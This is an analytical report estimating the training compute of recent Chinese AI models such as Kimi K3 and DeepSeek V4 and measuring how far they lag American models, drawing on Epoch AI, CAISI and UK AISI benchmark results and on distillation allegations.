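DeepSeek may not have wanted a much larger run. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, which has 8 or 16 billion active parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model's base version performed about as well as V4-Pro's (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). If both were trained on the same number of tokens, V4.1-Flash used between a sixth and a third of V4-Pro's compute.

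### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has published its weights and configuration. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model has 2.78 trillion parameters, with 104.2 billion active per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the same active count.

The number of training tokens is unknown. The launch post on Moonshot's product site, Kimi (2026), gives neither a token count nor the training hardware, and Tech Buzz China reports that Moonshot has not disclosed the size of its training data. It assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount that Meituan used for its LongCat 2.0 model, and arrives at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The plain formula gives slightly less for the same assumption:

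6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The assumed number of training tokens matters far more than that small discrepancy. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so its training used about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 would have used about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP if it had trained on the same number of tokens, and 3.1 × 10^25 if it had trained on 50 trillion.

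Even the low estimate is more than three times K2's compute, and the central estimate is seven times. K2 came out a year earlier, so Moonshot's runs have grown at least as fast as the Chinese trend and perhaps faster than the trend elsewhere. But the central estimate is only about equal to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 40 months before Moonshot's newer model.

Reinforcement learning could add a lot to K3's total training compute. In this stage the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, often inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes, some of them for testing rather than training. If each hosted a single attempt of 100,000 tokens, and generating and learning from a token took 8 FLOP per active parameter, the stage would have used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of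 the pre-training estimate. With a million tokens per attempt, it would have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the pre-training estimate. Moonshot also trained nine teacher models at this stage, then distilled their abilities into K3.

### Other large Chinese runs

Chinese developers have not documented any training runs larger than those of their 2024 models. Epoch AI searched for every model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and had found 33 by mid-2025. Four were Chinese: two of Z.ai's GLM models, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was slightly below the threshold. The table combines these estimates with the calculations for newer models.

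| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | Z.ai | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
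| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and assumed tokens |

The estimate for GLM-4-Plus, the largest run, is the weakest. Epoch AI inferred the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute was known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates for all three Chinese models in the published test results were too high, by factors of 1.13 to 4.6, so GLM-4-Plus may have used considerably less than the estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

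Meituan claims to have trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China considers the claim technically feasible, though nobody outside the company can verify it. Meituan said the chips have less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and suggests its older 910B. At the 910B's speed, 50,000 chips come to about 17,000 H100e. Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run took about 33 days, but Meituan has not disclosed the duration or the chips' utilization.

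By mid-2025, Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips with about as much compute as LongCat, so LongCat does not show that training runs on Chinese chips are getting larger.

### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but has not said which ones it used to pre-train V4, Chris McGuire notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). US officials have asserted that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, but McGuire does not give their evidence.

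There is also some evidence that Huawei chips were used to train V4, but not that they were used for pre-training. DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend platform, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, according to Tech Buzz China. "Training" could mean any stage from pre-training to final fine-tuning, and Huawei did not specify the stage in its own statement. *SLAI T-Rex*, a paper by another group, shows that Ascend chips can handle full-parameter post-training of V4 models, but that was separate work done after DeepSeek had built the models.

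*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but released only the Nvidia version. DeepSeek also checked its code for exact agreement with programs written for Nvidia's chips. These details suggest that Nvidia hardware remained central to its work, though they don't identify the chips in the pre-training cluster.

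The size of the run doesn't settle the matter either, because V4-Pro needed few enough chips for any of these accounts to be true:

- The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done it in about 160 days at the same efficiency.
- About 2,100 Blackwell B200s could have done it in two months at 40% utilization. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that around 140,000 Blackwell chips reached China in 2025.
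- The roughly 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder reportedly described to investors could have done it in six weeks to four months, assuming 30% utilization and allowing for interruptions. He mentioned them in July 2026, though, and DeepSeek may not have had them before V4's release in April.

Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. It attributes their preference for Nvidia chips partly to the unstable and poorly documented software of Chinese chips. DeepSeek therefore probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but it is unknown whether these were smuggled Blackwells or older chips it already had.

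### What limits the size of Chinese runs?

China's largest known clusters could train much larger models than these. Horinger could complete K3's estimated pre-training in about eight days at 40% utilization. That would be a poor use of Huawei's older chips, but even 10,000 H100e could complete the same run in roughly two months.

At $2 per H100-hour, K3's final run would have cost about $30 million. Tech Buzz China reports that Moonshot's latest funding round was $3.5 billion, so the company could have paid for a much larger final run, though it also has to pay for the experiments that precede one. If the final run took the same share of development compute that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute for the whole program cost $130 million to $320 million.

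American AI companies have much larger compute budgets than Chinese ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have between 10 and 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Both comparisons cover all of a laboratory's compute, but the gaps are about as large as the one between the known training runs.

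A K3-sized run entirely on Chinese chips would be possible but slower. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs could finish one in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days. Huawei would have to supply one developer with about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

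### Was the forecast ratio right?

Grok 4 is still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, so the comparison has to use a US model that was already a year old when K3 came out.

| Comparison | Ratio | Ratio implied by Epoch AI's preferred trends |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: Grok 4 and GLM-4-Plus | 14 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| July 2025: Grok 4 and Doubao-pro | 20 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| July 2026: Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 23 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
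| July 2026: Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

Each ratio is close to the forecast or above it. But Epoch AI fitted its trends to the ten largest models in each group, while these ratios compare single models, so one release can change them sharply. Before February 2025, the largest non-Chinese run with an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, no more than twice Doubao-pro's. Then xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and the ratio rose to 18 to 1.

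Averaging several models gives a somewhat narrower gap. In July 2025, the geometric mean of the five largest estimates in each group was about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP outside China, including Grok 4, and 1.6 × 10^25 in China, a ratio of about 10 to 1. That is close to the 11 to 1 of the preferred trends and above the 7 to 1 of the alternative fit. The 10 to 1 ratio is probably somewhat too low, because Epoch AI gives no number for several large American models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Two of the five non-Chinese estimates are also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4's is speculative and Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training.

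The same average for China had risen only about 23% by July 2026, to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have nearly tripled if it had followed Epoch AI's trend for China. K3 is the only newer model large enough to enter the top five.

For the ratio of these averages to reach 18 to 1, the average outside China would have had to grow about 2.1-fold in that year. That is less than half the 4.8-fold trend, and the new American clusters could easily support it. But the AI Futures Project, reviewing its own forecasts, reported that compute growth was on pace except possibly for the largest training run. American developers have not disclosed the training compute of K3's main rivals, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

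The missing Chinese models could change the result just as much. The known runs include no ByteDance model after Doubao-pro and no Alibaba model after Qwen-2.5, although both companies have access to large clusters abroad. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take only about 29,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% utilization. If ByteDance has done one, Grok 4 used 5 times as much compute. If instead K3 is among China's largest runs and an American developer has followed the 4.8-fold trend since Grok 4, the ratio is about 110 to 1.

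The forecast of 18 to 1 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The gap is still more likely to have widened than narrowed. It could have narrowed only if American runs almost stopped growing after mid-2025 or Chinese companies trained models several times larger than any they have documented.

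## How far behind are Chinese models?

On most broad, independent tests, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones between late 2025 and mid-2026. The gap has shrunk from its maximum of 14 months in May 2024, although the ratio of American to Chinese training compute probably rose. On some public rankings in mid-2026, the gap was only a few weeks, but reports from November suggest it may be growing again.

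### Epoch AI's measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students and questions on one scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, explains that the ECI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with capability. The index then finds the capability that best predicts each model's results, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

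To turn these scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last day when the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Repeating this for every day from 2023 to December 2025 gives an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

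With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, just below OpenAI's o3, which came out that April and scored 146.8. No Chinese model surpassed o3 during the rest of the year, so the lag had reached eight months by mid-December.

The average lag over three years is more reliable than the lag of any single model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, also scored 145.3, but its confidence interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2. At the top of that range it would have been ahead of every American model then available, and at the bottom it would have been at least about eight months behind.

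Epoch AI's later figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average. This gap is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese lag because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The average difference in that period was 8 ECI points, which is large for a four-month lag. In 2025, American models took about seven months to gain roughly as much, from o3 in April to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Both numbers can be right because the lag measures only how long ago the best American model was at the Chinese level, however far American models have advanced since. If a Chinese model matched the American frontier and a new American model came out 8 points higher the next day, the lag would be one day.

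### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a longer lag, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had suggested it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

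The table shows some of CAISI's results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | High school competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public code | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
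| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI also combined the results of all its tests using item response theory. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

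CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of six months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. But it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.8's 61%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

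The US government has an interest in the results of these tests. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI's agent software and its limits on how much text a model could process may have lowered V4 Pro's scores, but it applied the same limits to the American models.

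The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap on cybersecurity alone and put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, similarly puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August 2026 model, six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

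### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, is the strongest evidence that the gap had closed. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027.

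Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. K3 was therefore behind Fable 5 even in Moonshot's own results, which cover too few subjects to establish that K3 was better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

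Some independent results were nearly as good. According to RANE (2026), K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. RANE also reports that K3 ranked first in coding on Arena, where users vote on models' answers.

K3 did much worse in other tests. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 reports that it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 software flaws. The best American models gained full control of the software, known as arbitrary code execution, in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

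The measured lag depends heavily on which index is used, even for the same model on the same day. scaling01 finds that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Comparing trend lines instead of individual models gives lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. The ECI figures use scaling01's own estimate of K3's score, 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2), not an official Epoch AI result.

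Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI" and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's unofficial ECI is exactly on the Chinese trend line. Fedasiuk's claim holds for some kinds of coding, where K3 was at or near the frontier, but not for capability in general, given K3's results in mathematics and cybersecurity.

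These comparisons also cover only models that the public could use. Anthropic gave a few organizations access to a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161 and projects that Moonshot will reach that score in December 2026, more than eight months after Mythos Preview.

K3 soon lost its place near the top, falling to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

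### Why the measures disagree

Public benchmarks tend to understate the gap because the best models get nearly everything right on them. Suppose one model's odds of solving any task are ten times another's. On a hard test where the weaker model scores 10%, the stronger one scores about 53%. On an easy test where the weaker one scores 97%, the stronger one scores 99.7%, so the two look almost equal. CAISI's results have this pattern, with small gaps in school mathematics and large ones in cybersecurity.

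Developers can also prepare for public benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. Private tests such as PortBench are harder to prepare for. But the cybersecurity benchmark on which V4 Pro did badly is public, so a test's difficulty matters as well as its secrecy.

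A small difference in scores can reflect a long lag. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a general test of question answering and reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The difference had been about 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. That difference could be a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how fast American scores had been rising.

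Preference votes measure which answer people like. In Arena's front-end coding test, users see two web pages and choose the better one. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to Counterpoint Research. If the scores work like chess ratings, users would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. This is good evidence that K3 designs attractive web pages, but such votes are less likely to detect a difference in mathematics or cybersecurity. The gap in preference rankings is also narrow in Stanford University's AI Index 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) summarizes that report as suggesting that China has largely erased the American advantage, which is too strong a conclusion if it rests mainly on preferences.

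Long tasks can magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 32 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 72% of the time, while one that gets 93% right will finish about 10%. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

Even so, tests on long tasks don't always show a longer lag in months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It based the estimate on data from the research nonprofit METR on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

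### Two forecasts

In May 2025, Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year. It did not do so on the ECI, where the best Chinese models scored about 145 at the end of 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. China did nearly match the American models available when Heim wrote, since Alibaba's July model came within two points of o3, the best of them. But American developers had released much better models by December.

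*AI 2027* forecast that China would be three to six months behind through 2028. The lag was about eight months at the end of 2025, so the forecast was too optimistic about China. It fits 2026 better. The average lag for open-weight models, K3's ECI lag and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 are all within the three-to-six-month range, though V4 Pro's lag of eight months is outside it.

The forecast has been more accurate than the reasoning behind it. The AI Futures Project expected a short lag partly because it thought China would pool most of its compute in one national project, but there is no sign of this so far. It also argued that companies learn one another's methods quickly, so neither country could keep a large lead in algorithms. If the first assumption was wrong and the forecast was still about right, the quick spread of methods may matter more than the group thought.

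### The lag and the compute ratio

| When | Chinese models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best Chinese models | ECI | 14 months |
| Early 2025 | Open-weight models | UK AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese models | ECI | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
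| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, unofficial estimate | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mid-2026 | Open-weight models | UK AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | ECI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shortened on the ECI, in CAISI's tests and in UK AISI's. Part of the decline on the ECI reflects timing, since the July 2026 figure dates from K3's release and the December 2025 figure came after months without a better Chinese model. CAISI's two figures are more comparable because both describe new models, but the drop from eight to six months could reflect which models it tested. The lag has probably held steady or shrunk a little since 2025, and it is clearly shorter than in early 2024.

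There is less evidence for the most recent months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since July, so this 18-point difference can't be compared directly with K3's. The article projects that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented compute and American companies make distillation harder.

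The gap in training compute is much longer when measured in months. Epoch AI's trends imply an unconfirmed ratio of 18 to 1 for July 2026, which corresponds to a lag of about 22 months, up from 16 in January 2025. K3 is a more extreme case. Its estimated training compute was about the same as GPT-4's, which was 40 months old, but K3 was only about five months behind on the ECI.

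## Why is the capability gap smaller than the compute gap?

More than half of the difference comes from how the compute ratio is converted into a time lag. An 18-to-1 ratio in training compute implies a lag of 22 months if only compute improves, but about 13 months if training methods improve too. The best Chinese models were four to eight months behind. To be that close, their developers would have needed to get three to seven times as much out of each FLOP as their American rivals did. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably supplied a large part of this. The true compute ratio may also be lower than 18 to 1.

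### Converting a compute ratio into months

Suppose that American training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that better methods multiply the effect of each FLOP by a. If Chinese developers use the same methods with R times less compute, their lag is:

lag in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln a)

If American developers have 10 times as much compute as Chinese developers (R = 10), their compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), and better algorithms triple what each FLOP achieves every year (a = 3), then American effective compute a year ago was a fifteenth of today's. Chinese developers using today's methods have a tenth of today's American effective compute, a level American developers reached about 10 months ago. Without algorithmic progress, the lag would be about 17 months.

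The table gives the lag in months for g = 5.

| Compute ratio (R) | No algorithmic progress | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 to 1 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 18 to 1 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| 23 to 1 | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| 110 to 1 | 35 | 24 | 21 |

Epoch AI's trends implied that the largest US training run would use 18 times as much compute as the largest Chinese run in mid-2026. Grok 4 used 23 times as much as Kimi K3, but undisclosed training runs could put the true ratio anywhere from 5 to 110.

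*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that frontier training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, which gives the value of g. The best source for a is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares the training compute and exam scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds that shared algorithmic progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so a is about 3.5 a year. On a mathematics test, the gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4 a year.

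The formula assumes that growth is steady, that capability depends only on effective training compute, and that new methods reach both countries at once and help small runs as much as large ones. Epoch AI notes that some innovations give bigger gains at larger scale, which would make the lag longer.

Slower American growth would also lengthen the lag. If American training compute has only doubled each year since mid-2025, an 18-to-1 ratio corresponds to a lag of about 19 months.

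### What remains to be explained

At g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a six-month lag corresponds to an effective-compute ratio of about 4 to 1. If the actual compute ratio is 18 to 1, Chinese developers must be getting about 4.6 times as much from each FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Compute ratio | Extra efficiency needed for a four-month lag | For six months | For eight months |
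|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 4.1 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 18 to 1 | 7.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 23 to 1 | 9.3 times | 5.9 times | 3.8 times |

Some of this extra efficiency may be only apparent, because the compute ratios use the largest known training runs while the lags use the most capable models, and these may not be the same models. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If another American developer matched Grok 4 with half the compute, every number in the table falls by half.

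Efficiency also varies widely from one model to the next. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after adjusting for compute and release date. A five-fold difference in efficiency between one Chinese model and one American model would therefore be unremarkable. But the lag has stayed short for several Chinese developers over two years, which is hard to explain by luck with individual models.

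The compute needed to reach an old level of performance also falls faster than the average figure for a suggests. Among major developers, the amount needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly seven-fold a year. With a = 7, an 18-to-1 ratio means a lag of about 10 months instead of 13. Part of this faster rate overlaps with the explanations below, because it includes the effects of developers' private techniques and their use of stronger models as teachers.

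Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and they expect developers without enough compute to fall behind there. The lag could still be short, because compute may largely determine who reaches a level of capability first, while others reach it several months later with much less compute.

### Published methods and staff movement

The AI Futures Project argues that methods spread quickly because researchers read one another's papers, query rival models and change employers. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

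Researchers can quickly rediscover a method even when its developer reveals little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's version was less accurate but may have needed less compute.

However, the formula already assumes that methods spread instantly, and without that assumption the lag would be longer than 13 months. For example, if new methods reached Chinese developers six months late, an 18-to-1 ratio would mean a lag of about 15 months. The spread of methods is therefore essential to the explanation, but it can't account for a lag of six months unless Chinese developers also have methods that American ones lack.

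Epoch AI argues that copying helps both sides, because American developers can read Chinese papers and inspect open models. Researchers also move in both directions, with a strong pull toward the United States. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Copying saves research compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Even a developer that learned a rival's method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

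### Distillation

Distillation mainly helps whoever is behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI finds it the most convincing of the explanations it examined, and guesses that distillation could cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. That reduction is about as large as the extra efficiency in the table.

The evidence for "several-fold" savings is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the savings were several-fold on graduate-level science questions but more than a hundred-fold on a mathematics test.

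Capability also drops as the student gets smaller. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on the science questions. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives a breakdown by company. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's totals,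 which are much larger.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Alleged exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
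| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

A US government advisory then accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). In October, The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim relies largely on anonymous sources and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

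Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said distillation was a standard industry technique (Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026)). Chinese officials took a similar view in talks with American officials in July but offered to act if theft was proven, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

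Chinese researchers' own papers confirm that at least some Chinese models are trained on the output of American ones. Mediafax describes a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training data. These papers show that the method is ordinary practice, but provide little evidence of how much it helped the leading commercial models.

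The number of exchanges doesn't settle that either. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would provide 230 billion tokens if each contained 10,000, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax. That is less than 1% of the 35 trillion tokens Tech Buzz China assumes for K3's pre-training. But distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1, so even a small part of Moonshot's total could have substantially improved K3's post-training.

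DeepSeek-V4 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek two months before the model's release in April 2026. V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier in the US government's tests, with 1/52 of Grok 4's training compute. The formula predicts a lag of 17 or 18 months, so V4-Pro needed 8 or 9 times the efficiency of its American rivals. K3, about five months behind with 1/23 of Grok 4's compute, needed about 7 times. If distilling Claude were the main explanation, DeepSeek should have needed less extra efficiency than K3's developer, which had far more known exchanges. However, DeepSeek may have used other American models or escaped detection.

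### Chinese efficiency gains

Moonshot claims that changes to K3's architecture, data and training gave it about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That is slightly less than the 3- to 3.5-fold annual progress that the formula uses for all developers. Even if the claim is accurate, Moonshot was roughly keeping up with general progress rather than overtaking American developers.

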